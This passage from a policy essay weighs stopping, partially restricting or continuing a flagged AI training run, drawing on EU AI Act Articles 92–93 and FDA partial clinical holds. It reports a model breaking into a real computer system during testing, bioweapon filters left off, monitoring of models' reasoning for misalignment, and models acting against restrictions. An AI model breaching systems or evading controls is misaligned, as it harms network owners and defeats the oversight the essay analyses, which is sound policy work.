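Partial orders also let evidence accumulate, though a complete stop that exempts outside evaluators would produce most of the same test results. An order that allows some training can provide evidence of how the tested ability grows as training continues. An authority could permit four days of RL in a sealed environment, then repeat the test and compare the scores. This training would make the model more capable, so the authority should permit it only when earlier results are comfortably below the threshold.

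Developers and states may also find a partial order easier to accept. O'Brien and colleagues list reasons companies hesitate to restrict their own models, including reputation, revenue, legal exposure and the fear of falling behind less careful competitors. They propose graduated measures partly to make companies more willing to act as a precaution. Finke similarly argues that states will want a way out of any agreement and are more likely to violate one that takes away too much sovereignty. These are predictions about companies' products and international treaties, and neither work measures how anyone would respond to an order on a single run. Still, the effect is plausible, because a developer that expects a full stop after every alarming result has a reason to run fewer tests or interpret them generously, and a less drastic first step weakens that incentive.

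A developer's acceptance of a restriction can also be a sign that it requires too little. The developer in the example would have little objection to a release bar, which would require nothing of it for 55 days. A complete stop can be ordered in one sentence, while the model order for partial restrictions has nine paragraphs and leaves room for dispute over what counts as safety fine-tuning, a sealed environment or a review by a person. I think the combination is still better for a suspected cyber ability that outside testers can measure within weeks, mainly because the restrictions tighten automatically if the first new results are bad.

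### What Article 93 allows

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act already gives the European Commission graduated powers over providers of general-purpose models. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may ask a provider to comply with its basic duties, such as documentation, or to take measures to reduce a risk. It may also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it (European Commission, *Article 93*, text as of 27 July 2026). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

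The article's main evidential requirement applies only to risk-reducing measures. Before requesting them, the Commission needs an evaluation under Article 92 that has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". A systemic risk is, roughly, one that is specific to the most capable models and could significantly affect the EU market through its effects on health, safety, rights or society. The article sets no such condition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. On its face, the Commission therefore needs more evidence to request a safeguard than a recall, though one would expect the opposite in a graduated scheme. The drafters may have assumed that a recall would never be necessary and appropriate on weak evidence. The general EU principle of proportionality supports that reading, but the article doesn't set a standard of evidence for recalls.

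The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks. The office can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model and its source code. Detailed rules for these evaluations took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Neither article provides for a temporary order during an evaluation. In the example, the only evidence on the day of the flag is the developer's own ten attempts, so the Commission could not yet require risk-reducing measures.

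It is also doubtful whether Article 93 applies to a model still in training. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are on the market. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is on the market or in service. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, finds it unclear whether this exemption covers all of pre-training and later training or only some of it. The measures in Article 93 also suggest that it is meant for models on the market, since a company can't recall a model it hasn't supplied to anyone.

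The European Commission's guidelines partly support the opposite view. Under them, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies throughout the lifecycle. The developer in the example would have had to notify the Commission before RL began. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question. A duty to notify also doesn't give the Commission power to halt the run.

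Internal use might bring the model within the Act before release. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model counts as placed on the market once the provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Pistillo argues that an internal system could meet this description, and the coding assistant in the example might do so. But the recital excludes purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer would probably rely on that exclusion for a tool used only in research.

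The Commission's position would be stronger if the developer had already sold an earlier version of the model from the same pre-training run. Under the guidelines' definition, the flagged version would then be the same model, already on the market, and further RL would be part of its lifecycle. The Commission could also use the article's third paragraph, which lets it make binding the risk-reducing commitments that a provider offers during talks with the AI Office. Within days of a flag, a developer could offer to bar release and cut off tools, and the paragraph doesn't require a completed evaluation. For a wholly new model that nobody has used outside development, the Commission would probably have to rely on the informal cooperation that the AI Office encourages during training.

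## The case for letting the run continue until the danger is confirmed

A complete stop and a partial restriction both rely on evidence that may turn out to be wrong. The alternative is to impose nothing until the check is over. In the invented example, the developer would finish training and start selling access four days before the result arrives.

Some people who favour continuing the run oppose binding limits on AI development in general. Others accept that a model may be dangerous but think its developer can keep working under stronger safeguards, such as closer monitoring of the model's behaviour. Both groups can point to the poor quality of early evidence of danger.

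### False alarms

Small tests raise many false alarms. A model with a long-run success rate of 10% is well below the example's trigger of 25%, yet it has about a 7% chance of succeeding three or more times in a ten-attempt test, which is enough to set off the trigger. If the developer repeats the test on ten successive checkpoints, the chance of at least one false alarm is slightly more than half.

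Different tests can also give different impressions of the same model. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model called Model 2. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2's gain on a general index of abilities equaled about a month of ordinary progress. But on a test of diagnosing problems from Anthropic's past work, Model 2 solved 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for the earlier Mythos 5. An authority could have seen a small step or a large one, depending on which test it had chosen as the trigger.

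Later evidence sometimes reverses a first impression. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 claim that automated research posed a very low risk of catastrophe. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says the reviewers would probably have disagreed with the claim based on the evidence Anthropic first presented. They came to agree after further tests of the model, Opus 4.6, partly because nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any key field of research.

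But part of that reassurance came from releasing the model and seeing that nothing happened. If the model had been dangerous, the evidence would have been an incident. Tests can also miss danger. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). A developer whose test has stopped registering gains may get no warning.

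### The cost of delay

A false alarm delays the developer's sales and the model's benefits to everyone else. If the suspected danger is a cyber ability, those benefits include defence, since a model that can break into networks can also find the weaknesses that defenders need to repair.

Developers sometimes accept such losses voluntarily. Anthropic discovered during one run that the model had been learning to misbehave from a faulty dataset. Fixing the fault largely corrected the behaviour, but the company still went back to a point before the error and trained again, as thezvi recounts. How much a delay sets a developer back also depends on how quickly the check can be done. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that slowing down should mean taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed delay.

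### Rivals and binding limits

A halt has a bigger downside if competitors keep working. An analyst known as ChrisGPT told Axios that if every other leading company slowed down, Anthropic would most likely be first to reach artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most kinds of work.

President Trump makes a similar argument about China. In September he described efforts against AI as a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026). He was milder in an interview on 6 November, saying he didn't mind guardrails on AI safety but adding, "I don't want to put us in a deep second position", according to Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026). Later that month, at the Asia-Pacific summit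 in Shenzhen, he said of AI that "we have to be careful", VOA reported. He did not endorse a binding limit on training in any of these remarks. Some members of Congress want one, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat who has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

China's promise of greater cooperation on AI after the November summit neither commits Beijing to binding limits nor rules them out. Chinese developers may also doubt the motives of American companies that call for restraint. A commentary from a research centre at Fudan University, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), points out that Anthropic called for a slowdown in June, days after reportedly filing to sell shares at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion.

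Trump said in the November interview that China was a year behind. If he is right, a 60-day halt of the leading American run would use up about a sixth of the lead. A company whose closest rival is two months behind would lose its whole lead. *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (Boak, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as answering that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", though he also wants the government's help with international coordination.

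The leader's progress also helps its rivals. Anthropic's August report acknowledges that competitors train on its models' outputs, use its research and invest more once they see what is possible, so a pause by the leader would slow them a little too. thezvi adds that the company does not design its security to keep out nation states. A lead is worth much less if a rival government can steal the weights.

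Trump says his administration has stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and stopping something "potentially bad" means acting before anyone has confirmed the danger. He also told 60 Minutes, without naming anyone, that after a report of wrongdoing with AI, the Justice Department had warned the head of a big AI company to get ready for jail. He agreed that the person then changed everything. He objects mainly to rules that would bind the government and the companies in advance. Officials can make an informal threat with less evidence than a written order would need, and the threat has no expiry date.

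### Continuing under safeguards

Anthropic took the second position in its Risk Report of 14 August 2026. According to Axios, the company said it would not need a pause on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low". It also concluded that continued development passed a cost-benefit test. Its staff were using Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data.

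The main safeguard is monitoring. AI models read records of Anthropic's internal use of its models, including the models' written reasoning, and pass the most worrying cases to staff. The company also reviews a new model before staff use it, and at first gave Model 2 only to users working under stronger controls. The report argues that a misaligned model would probably need several attempts to do serious harm, and that monitoring would catch at least one. If so, the company can learn more by watching a model work than by leaving it idle. thezvi doubts that the warning signs would be so easy to distinguish from the misbehaviour developers already tolerate.

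Several safeguards have failed without anyone noticing for months. Anthropic's filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not run on 133 million exchanges with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In April 2026, an Anthropic model broke into a real computer system during a test. The company took about three months to discover this, and began looking two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's congressional office. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed both problems itself, but the failures weaken an argument that depends on the safeguards working.

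That break-in was one of three. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which also announced pauses in some of the company's work, explains that the models were running without cyber safeguards so that testers could measure their abilities. An error in an outside company's test environment had connected them to the internet. Checking a flagged run requires the same kind of test, so some safeguards would be off while the model attempted its most dangerous tasks. Partial restrictions that allow testing have this weakness too, so an inspector should confirm that the test environment is sealed before any test begins.

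Anthropic's plans for better safeguards are also voluntary. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "no hard commitments". Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the August report but had not done so. An authority that let a flagged run continue because of the developer's safeguards would have to make those safeguards compulsory and inspect them.

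### When a safeguard becomes a restriction

An order that lets the run continue but requires the developer to monitor everything the model does can be only a safeguard or a partial restriction, depending on what happens when the monitoring fails. If the developer has to pay a fine but may carry on, the order is only a safeguard, because it forbids no work on the model. If the work must stop until the monitoring is running again, the order is a partial restriction, because it forbids unmonitored work.

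The difference can amount to weeks. Suppose that on the day of the flag the developer monitors its staff's use of the model but not the RL run, and needs 21 days to extend the monitoring. If the authority enforces the monitoring requirement with a fine, RL still ends on day 40. If it makes monitoring a condition of continuing, RL pauses for 21 days and the release moves from day 56 to day 77. The model order in the previous section openly suspends training, yet its delay for a model that passed its first round of tests would be 20 days, one day shorter. An authority could also stop the run indefinitely, without openly ordering a stop, by setting a condition that nobody can meet, such as proof that the model has no hidden abilities.

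Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring tools alert safety and security staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and automatically pause work if the staff can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic has said it built a similar tool. An unresolved alert can be much weaker evidence than four successful break-ins in ten attempts, so both companies have accepted that some work should stop before anyone confirms a danger. They can still decide for themselves when to resume. If an authority required the tool and only outside reviewers could clear an alert, each automatic pause would be a provisional restriction.

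### Orders that come too easily

A partial order can cause so little disruption that an authority issues it without much thought. Officials can expect blame if they let a dangerous model through, but few people will notice if they hold back a harmless one. A complete stop is disruptive, which gives officials a reason to hesitate. A bar on release disrupts nothing until the planned release date, so they might impose one after every odd result and renew it whenever a check was inconclusive. With tests for several dangers on every checkpoint, most runs could spend some time under an order. Developers would come to treat the orders as a formality, and officials might choose a mild order when the evidence warranted a complete stop.

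One remedy is to repeat the test before issuing an order. Requiring three successes in each of two rounds of ten attempts would cut the chance of a false alarm from 7% to about 0.5% for the model with a true success rate of 10%. But it would also catch fewer dangerous models. A model with a true rate of 40% has an 83% chance of being flagged in one round, but only 69% in both. Repetition doesn't help if the simulated network is too easy to break into, because every round has the same fault.

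The authority could also make every order expire on a fixed date, require new evidence to renew it, and publish how many orders ended with the model cleared. These rules would discourage careless orders without forcing the authority to wait for certainty.

### Waiting as a decision

Letting the run continue until the danger is confirmed is also a choice made under uncertainty, and it favours the developer in borderline cases. If the model's true success rate is 30%, which is above the trigger, and confirmation takes 35 successes in 100 attempts, as in the model order, the test would confirm the danger only about 16% of the time. Even with 400 attempts at the same level of confidence, the chance would be only about 60%. The opposite rule, keeping the run stopped until safety is confirmed, is similarly hard for safe models to satisfy. A model with a true rate of 20% would have about a 19% chance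 of scoring 16 or fewer in its first 100 attempts and being allowed to resume training.

The choice of rule also affects how quickly the check is done. If training continues during the check, the developer has little reason to hurry a process that might stop the run. Suspending training gives the developer a strong reason to supply engineers and chips for the check, but also more reason to press for a favourable result.

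Waiting is easier to defend when the check will end before the next irreversible step. If testers could settle the question by day 20, the developer would still be 36 days from handing the weights to the cloud company. The risks in the meantime would be theft, internal use and 20 more days of RL. A 60-day check would end after the handover, so the authority would need at least a bar on release to prevent the handover.

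## What the FDA's partial clinical holds show

The FDA, the US drug regulator, orders hundreds of temporary halts to drug trials every year. When a trial raises a concern, the agency can impose a clinical hold on all or part of the work with the drug, often before anyone knows whether the drug caused the problem. The FDA wrote its rules for drug companies and patients, so they apply to a flagged training run only by analogy. They show how an experienced regulator chooses between a partial and a full hold, and what it needs to know first.

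### How a hold works

American law bars companies from shipping an unapproved drug across state lines. To test one on people, a company or researcher, whom the FDA calls the sponsor, requests an exemption by filing an investigational new drug application, as FDA's *Administrative Processing of Clinical Holds for Investigational New Drug Applications* (2026) explains. One application can cover several trials, which may begin 30 days after the FDA receives it unless the agency orders a hold.

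Under section 312.42 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the FDA may issue a hold that delays a proposed trial or suspends an ongoing one. A hold may cover one or more of the trials under an application. While an ongoing trial is on hold, the sponsor may not recruit new patients, and patients already in the trial should come off the drug unless the FDA specifically permits them to continue for their own safety.

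The term "partial hold" comes from the FDA's guidance and doesn't appear in the rule. The FDA's *Submitting and Reviewing Complete Responses to Clinical Holds* (2000) defines a complete hold as one that delays or suspends all the clinical work under an application, and a partial hold as one that delays or suspends only some of it, such as one trial or part of a trial. According to *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), the procedure manual of the agency's drug centre, a partial hold can also let current trials proceed while barring additional ones, which is close to a scaling freeze.

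Before ordering a hold, the FDA has to try to resolve the problem with the sponsor, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. In 2000 the agency wrote that discussion resolved most potential holds, particularly those over inadequate monitoring of patients. If the talks fail, a division director decides whether to order the hold. Staff can deliver the order by telephone, and must identify the trials it covers and briefly give the reason. Within 30 days the FDA sends a written explanation, including the steps the sponsor must take.

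The sponsor then submits a complete response, which addresses every problem in the FDA's letter. The agency has 30 days to reply in writing, and it can lift the hold, keep it or turn a complete hold into a partial one. An incomplete response doesn't start the 30-day period. A sponsor that disagrees with the FDA's reasons can ask the agency to reconsider.

If the FDA does nothing for 30 days after receiving a new application, the trials may begin. But a trial on hold stays stopped even if the FDA misses its deadline for answering the sponsor, because it can resume only after the FDA gives notice. The hold lasts until the sponsor corrects the problem or otherwise satisfies the agency. In the dispute over what should happen after an inconclusive check, the FDA's practice therefore matches the position of Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to provide evidence of safety.

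In the 60-day example, this procedure would be slower than the complete stop described earlier. The authority could halt the run by telephone on the day of the flag. If the developer needed the full test results to respond, it would submit them on day 60 and might wait until day 90 for an answer. The release would then slip from day 56 to day 146. A shorter reply period would suit training runs better, particularly if the evaluators who produced the results already worked for the authority.

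The FDA also distinguishes a hold from a request for information, which lets the sponsor carry on while the agency reviews the new data. Similarly, a safeguard on a training run differs from a restriction because it lets the run continue as planned during the review.

### One set of grounds

The grounds for a hold depend on the type of trial. In phase 1, which usually means the first small trials in people, the main grounds are these:

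- The trial exposes people, or would expose them, to an "unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury".
- The investigators, who are the doctors running the trial, are not qualified to run it.
- The brochure that tells investigators about the drug is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete.
- The application doesn't contain enough information to assess the risks.

In phases 2 and 3, the larger trials that test whether a drug works, the FDA can also put a trial on hold if its design is clearly too poor to meet its aims.

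The rule sets no lower standard of evidence for a partial hold than for a complete one. Under the drug centre's manual, reviewers determine whether the drug or the trial meets "the criteria for imposing a clinical hold", and this instruction appears under a heading that covers both kinds of hold. Holds are discretionary under the rule, so officials may in practice want stronger evidence before imposing a complete one, but the manual doesn't require it.

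The scope of a hold depends mainly on where the problem lies. When the FDA was writing the rule in 1987, a commenter objected that halting a study with six investigators because one was unqualified would be unreasonable. The agency replied in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* that the hold would ordinarily cover only that investigator's part. It would need the same evidence that the investigator was unqualified whether it stopped one site or six. By this logic, an authority that had found a dangerous cyber ability in a model would cut off the model's tools because the danger lies in its use of them. Uncertainty about the ability would not be a reason to prefer the narrower order.

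The standard is low for complete holds too. The FDA can stop every trial of a drug because information is missing, without showing that the drug has harmed anyone. In the example, ten attempts leave the model's true success rate very uncertain, so an authority with an equivalent rule could reasonably decide that it lacked the information to assess the risk and order a complete stop on the day of the flag. However, missing information counts against a drug sponsor because the sponsor must supply it before starting a trial, and most AI developers have no such duty before a training run.

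One part of the rule does link particular grounds to a narrower order. It covers trials that the sponsor has not designed to be adequate and well controlled, for example because they lack a proper comparison group. The FDA may hold such a trial if there is reasonable evidence that it is drawing patients away from a better-designed one, if there isn't enough of the drug for both, or if another drug has shown a better balance of benefit and risk. The agency then ordinarily intends to stop only new enrolment and let people already taking the drug continue. The order is narrower because the agency hasn't found that the drug endangers the people taking it.

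The larger difference in the FDA's obligations is between a hold and a termination. A termination ends all trials under an application and requires the sponsor to recall or dispose of unused supplies. Both can rest on the same finding of unreasonable and significant risk. But before terminating an application, the agency normally has to propose it in writing, allow 30 days for an answer and offer a hearing if it rejects the answer. It can skip those steps only if it concludes there is an "immediate and substantial danger" to people's health. The wording on effectiveness is also stricter for termination. Studies that "strongly suggest" a drug doesn't work can justify a hold on a poorly controlled trial, while terminating a phase 2 or 3 programme on this ground requires "convincing evidence".

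The precedent therefore supports requiring less proof and less procedure for a temporary restriction than for a permanent one. It does not directly support requiring less evidence for a partial restriction than for a complete one. Support for that claim would have to come from decision theory or the law of interim orders.

In 1987 some companies wanted the FDA to give 48 hours' notice of a safety hold, and wanted other holds to take effect only after they had exhausted every appeal. The FDA refused because it had only 30 days to review a new application, and sponsors could significantly change an ongoing trial without telling the agency in advance. A training run can change faster than a drug trial, so this argument also applies well to AI training.

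### How often, why and for how long

Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023) has the most useful count because it separates complete holds from partial ones. The FDA's drug centre imposed 380 holds in fiscal year 2022, up from 198 in 2012. Of the 380, 259 were complete and 121, just under a third, were partial. The biologics centre, which handles products including gene therapies and vaccines, imposed 115 holds in calendar year 2022, but Pink Sheet doesn't divide these into complete and partial.

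The Wall Street Journal used a freedom of information request to obtain a much higher count of 747 holds across the agency in 2022, up from an average of 664 a year between 2017 and 2021, according to *Is the FDA Pressing Pause on More Cancer Trials?* (2024). The two centres' totals in Pink Sheet add up to only 495. One of those totals covers a fiscal year, which could explain some of the 252-hold gap but hardly all of it. The two publications may have counted different things, so neither figure is a firm basis for a rate.

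Most new applications go ahead without a hold. In fiscal year 2013, the drug centre held 125 of the 1,410 it received, or about 9%, most often over chemistry and manufacturing. The FDA also analysed 956 cancer products whose sponsors applied between 2014 and 2017. It had held 75 of them, two-thirds before the first trial began. The usual concerns were safety, the starting dose, the plan for raising the dose, and which patients could take part. These holds resemble a refusal to let a training run start more than an order to interrupt one.

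The best figures on duration come from a 2023 study of clinical holds on cell and gene therapies, which found 33 publicly announced holds between 2020 and 2022. They lasted 6.2 months on average, and some more than 19 months. By the end of the study, the FDA had lifted 80% of them. Most followed a clinical problem such as a death or a serious side effect, and a quarter concerned chemistry or manufacturing. For at least half of the lifted holds, the agency had required a change to the trial plan. An order restricting or stopping a training run might similarly end with the developer continuing under new conditions.

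None of these figures breaks down reasons or durations by type of hold, so they can't show whether partial holds end sooner than complete ones or more often turn out to have been unnecessary. The 33 cases are also an incomplete sample, because neither the FDA nor the sponsor has to announce a hold, although listed companies usually disclose theirs to shareholders. In 2017 Joshua Sharfstein, a former deputy head of the FDA, and colleagues proposed that the agency disclose every hold and publish its reasons within 10 days of imposing or lifting one. An authority over AI training could do the same from the start, and could then measure how often its holds were false alarms.

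The drug centre imposed more than twice as many complete holds as partial ones in 2022. This bears on the worry that officials would issue mild orders too freely, since partial holds have not crowded out complete ones. But critics think the agency imposes holds too readily. Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA official, told Pink Sheet that reviewers raise questions on the 29th day of the 30-day review and that some trials never come off hold. Two members of Congress complained in 2023 that the biologics centre was putting gene therapy trials on hold over problems it could have settled by talking to sponsors. Peter Marks, who ran the centre, blamed inexperienced sponsors, applications that lacked key information and his staff's workload.

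An unnecessary hold can also harm a company financially beyond the delay itself. In the 2023 investigation, share prices fell after a hold and generally did not recover after the FDA lifted it. A small company may then run short of money and abandon other products. The leading AI developers are far larger, but an order on one training run could still affect how investors view the whole company.

### Three partial holds

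**Magrolimab** is an antibody that Gilead was testing against acute myeloid leukaemia and myelodysplastic syndromes, a group of bone marrow cancers. In January 2022 the FDA imposed a partial hold on trials that combined it with azacitidine, an existing cancer drug. Gilead reported that unexpected serious reactions were unevenly split between trial groups, but with no clear trend. New patients could not join during the hold, but those already enrolled could continue treatment. The FDA lifted the hold in April 2022.

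In February 2024, Gilead ended a phase 3 trial in leukaemia because the magrolimab combination had not worked and patients receiving it had a higher risk of death. Other trials of the drug also showed a higher risk. This time the FDA put every study of magrolimab in both diseases on hold, and Gilead stopped developing it for blood cancers.

Much of the evidence that settled whether the drug was safe came from a large trial that could not have recruited anyone under the first hold, so it does not show that the FDA should have kept that hold in place. When the agency lifted the hold in 2022, it judged that the trials could proceed, but nobody yet knew whether the drug was safe. An authority that lets a flagged training run resume after 60 days will similarly not yet know whether the run is safe, and should keep testing. The FDA also imposed a partial hold on quite thin evidence, although its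 rule would have allowed a complete hold on the same grounds.

Novartis sold the gene therapy OAV101 as an intravenous treatment for young children with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles. It was also testing injections into the spinal fluid. In October 2019 the FDA imposed a partial hold on the spinal trials after a small study in animals found inflammation in clusters of nerve cells beside the spinal cord, and sometimes damage to the cells themselves. The hold stopped enrolment at the highest dose. Novartis had already filled the groups receiving the two lower doses, and the hold did not affect the intravenous treatment.

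The FDA lifted the hold in August 2021, after 21 months and further animal research, and approved the spinal injection in November 2025. The worry had been reasonable, and the research allowed the programme to continue. Of the three cases, this is the closest to a flagged training run, because the evidence was a warning from a test and the order limited how far the sponsor could go. But the sponsor could study the danger in animals without exposing another patient. Developers have no equally safe way to learn what a larger model would do, although a sealed test environment comes fairly close for the model they already have.

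Sanofi was testing the pill tolebrutinib in phase 3 trials for multiple sclerosis and myasthenia gravis, two diseases in which the immune system attacks the body. In June 2022 the FDA imposed a partial hold after a small number of patients suffered liver injuries. Sanofi stopped enrolling patients in the United States, and American patients who had taken the drug for less than 60 days had to stop taking it. Those who had taken it for longer could continue, and the trials carried on in other countries.

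Later results confirmed the risk of liver injury, and one patient died after a liver transplant. But the drug also slowed the progress of disability in a form of multiple sclerosis that has few treatments. In December 2025 the FDA declined to approve it. The partial hold had let existing patients complete a trial that showed both the benefit and the harm. If the agency had stopped all treatment worldwide, which it had no power to do, doctors would have learned less about both.

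Other cases show that the FDA can tailor a hold precisely. In a trial of the cancer drug emavusertib, it barred new patients but let those who were benefiting continue at no more than 300 milligrams twice a day, according to OncLive's *FDA Places Partial Clinical Hold on Study Evaluating Emavusertib*. The dose limit is reasonably comparable to a limit on what staff may do with a flagged model. In a trial of lorigerlimab, another cancer drug, the manufacturer had already paused enrolment after serious safety events in four patients, including one death linked to the treatment. CancerNetwork's *FDA Issues Partial Clinical Hold on Lorigerlimab Trial in Gynecologic Cancers* reports that the FDA then imposed a partial hold. After that, the company could not restart enrolment on its own.

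Under the biologics centre's procedure, if a sponsor has stopped a trial for safety and is investigating, the centre may impose a hold without first trying to resolve the problem through discussion. An authority could do the same when an AI company voluntarily pauses a training run, but this might make companies less willing to announce pauses.

Some holds follow false alarms. In October 2023 the FDA stopped enrolment in trials of the lymphoma drug lacutamab after a patient died of a severe immune reaction. Patients who were benefiting could continue if they consented again. The FDA lifted the hold in January 2024. The manufacturer, Innate Pharma, said that it and the agency had determined that the drug did not cause the death. Magrolimab's first hold lasted about as long, and its trials also resumed, but that drug turned out to be harmful. The length of a hold and the fact that it was lifted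 therefore do not reliably show whether the original concern was correct.

These cases cannot be used to calculate a success rate for partial holds. They are known because companies announced them, and they are useful examples because something notable happened afterwards. The drug centre imposed 121 partial holds in 2022, and a proper sample would have to include most of them. Calculating a rate would also require deciding what counts as success and estimating what would have happened under a complete hold or no hold. No record shows which patients avoided injury because a trial stopped recruiting.

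### Holds while a slower case proceeds

The FDA sometimes uses a hold to protect patients during a longer legal process. *The Use of Clinical Holds Following Clinical Investigator Misconduct* (FDA, 2004) deals with doctors who break the rules of a trial, for example by falsifying safety data or enrolling patients whose health puts them at extra risk. Before the agency can disqualify such an investigator, it has to set out the violations, hear an explanation and offer a formal hearing. The head of the FDA then makes a decision, which the investigator can challenge in court. This generally takes many months or years, during which the investigator remains free to treat patients in trials.

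A hold can take effect the same day. It can be complete or partial, and may cover only the site where the investigator works. At an early stage, the FDA considers how serious the violation is for patients and how certain it is that the misconduct took place. Even preliminary evidence, such as a report from the sponsor before any inspection, may justify a hold if it is credible and suggests a substantial risk. Poor record-keeping alone probably would not justify one. Once the agency has enough evidence to begin disqualification, it presumes patients are at risk.

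The hold ends when the risk to patients ends, even if the legal case continues. A sponsor can remove that risk by replacing the investigator, for instance. If the investigator ran the trial alone, a plan for outside monitoring might be enough.

In its guidance on clinical holds for misconduct, the FDA openly weighs how certain it is against how serious the threat to patients is. The guidance makes no separate allowance for partial holds, and preliminary evidence can support either a partial or a complete hold. The agency expected to use holds for misconduct infrequently, so the guidance is better evidence of what the FDA thinks it may do than of what it regularly does.

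The same approach could apply to a developer that had concealed test results or trained beyond an agreed limit. Proving a violation and fixing a penalty might take a year, and the model would be on sale by then. The authority could bar release immediately and lift the bar once outside evaluators had repeated the tests, even if the case over the original conduct was still open. In the example, nobody has accused the developer of anything, so the authority would need a rule that, like the FDA's, allows a restriction without a finding of fault.

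### Where the analogy breaks down

In most of the drug cases, the FDA left part of the work running because stopping it could harm patients. Someone with leukaemia who is responding to a drug may die without it. The balance of risk and benefit can also change with the patient, even when the side effect is the same. In July 2014 the FDA put the first trial of TKM-Ebola on hold after healthy volunteers showed raised levels of cytokines, signalling proteins of the immune system. In August, during the Ebola outbreak, it eased this to a partial hold, which made it possible to give the drug to infected people, as *Humanitarian Access to Unapproved Interventions in Public Health Emergencies of International Concern* recounts. Unlike the healthy volunteers, infected patients stood to benefit from the drug, which might have saved their lives.

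No one depends on an unreleased model in this way, so the strongest medical reason for a partial hold does not apply to a flagged run. The analogy is closer if the developer has already released an earlier version to hospitals or emergency services and the order would cover that version.

A second difference is that a drug does nothing until someone takes it. If the sponsor locks up the supplies, the danger to new patients ends, and the drug doesn't get stronger in storage. A model connected to tools can take actions that nobody asked for, and it becomes more capable if training continues. A partial hold on a drug can rely on doctors to follow the new instructions, but a partial restriction on a model may also have to work even if the model acts against it. This is a reason to choose restrictions that don't depend on the model's behaviour, such as a halt to RL.

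The risk also falls on different people. Trial patients have consented, doctors examine them regularly, and the number exposed is known. The FDA can stop a trial after four serious reactions and protect the patients who have not yet taken the drug. This approach depends on early harms being small compared with later ones. A model that breaks into networks could affect people who never agreed to take part, and the first serious incident might be large. An authority over AI would therefore have to act on test results more often than the FDA does, without waiting for people to be harmed. The FDA also does this when a test result is worrying enough, as it did with OAV101.

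Finally, no authority has power over a frontier training run comparable to the FDA's legal power over a trial sponsor. The FDA can identify the sponsor, which has applied for permission to conduct its trials and told the agency what it plans to do. The sponsor must stop when told to. If it refuses, the FDA can terminate the application and require the sponsor to recall the unused drug.

A sponsor can also challenge the FDA in court. In 2019 the FDA had a partial hold on Regenxbio's gene therapy RGX-314 for one eye disease and a complete hold on the same product for another. Regenxbio sued, claiming that the agency had acted without warning or a reasoned explanation. The FDA lifted the hold two months later, in January 2020, so no court ruled on whether its reasons were good enough. An AI developer with a rival close behind would probably sue sooner, and an authority could better defend its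 reasons if it had recorded them on the day of the order.

The FDA's holds apply only in the United States, as the tolebrutinib trials showed. When a drug trial continues abroad, any harm falls on patients there, whose own regulators can protect them. But a model trained abroad can attack American networks from there, and a national authority that copied the FDA's procedure could not put that training run on hold.

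## Whether a narrower restriction needs less evidence

The FDA's practice doesn't support the idea that a narrower order can rest on thinner evidence. Decision theory supports it on one condition, about how much protection the authority gives up in exchange for a less burdensome order. The law on interim orders is divided. None of the judges and legislators discussed here had AI training in mind, so their tests apply to a flagged run only by analogy.

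### The rule

Let p be the probability that the flagged model is dangerous, and H the harm it would do if it is dangerous and nobody restricts it. An order averts a share of that harm, e, and costs C in delay, idle chips and lost benefits. The authority incurs the cost whether or not the alarm is justified, but the order averts harm only if the model really is dangerous. The order is therefore worth imposing when

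p × e × H > C

Dividing both sides by e × H gives the evidence threshold, the lowest probability of danger at which the order is worth imposing:

p > C / (e × H)

Narrowing an order reduces its cost (C), which lowers the evidence threshold, but also weakens its protection (e), which raises the threshold. The threshold falls only if the cost shrinks by a larger proportion than the protection does. Halving both leaves the threshold unchanged, while halving the cost and cutting the protection to a quarter doubles it.

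The threshold shows only whether an order is better than no order. To choose between two orders, the authority has to compare the extra harm the wider one prevents with the extra burden it imposes.

### The rule in numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that the harm would be 20,000 units. A complete stop prevents 90% of it but causes a loss of 600 units, while a bar on release prevents half and causes a loss of 100. If each day of delay causes a loss of 10 units, a 60-day stop accounts for the 600. The bar's five-day delay would cause a loss of 50, so 100 is a cautious figure for the bar.

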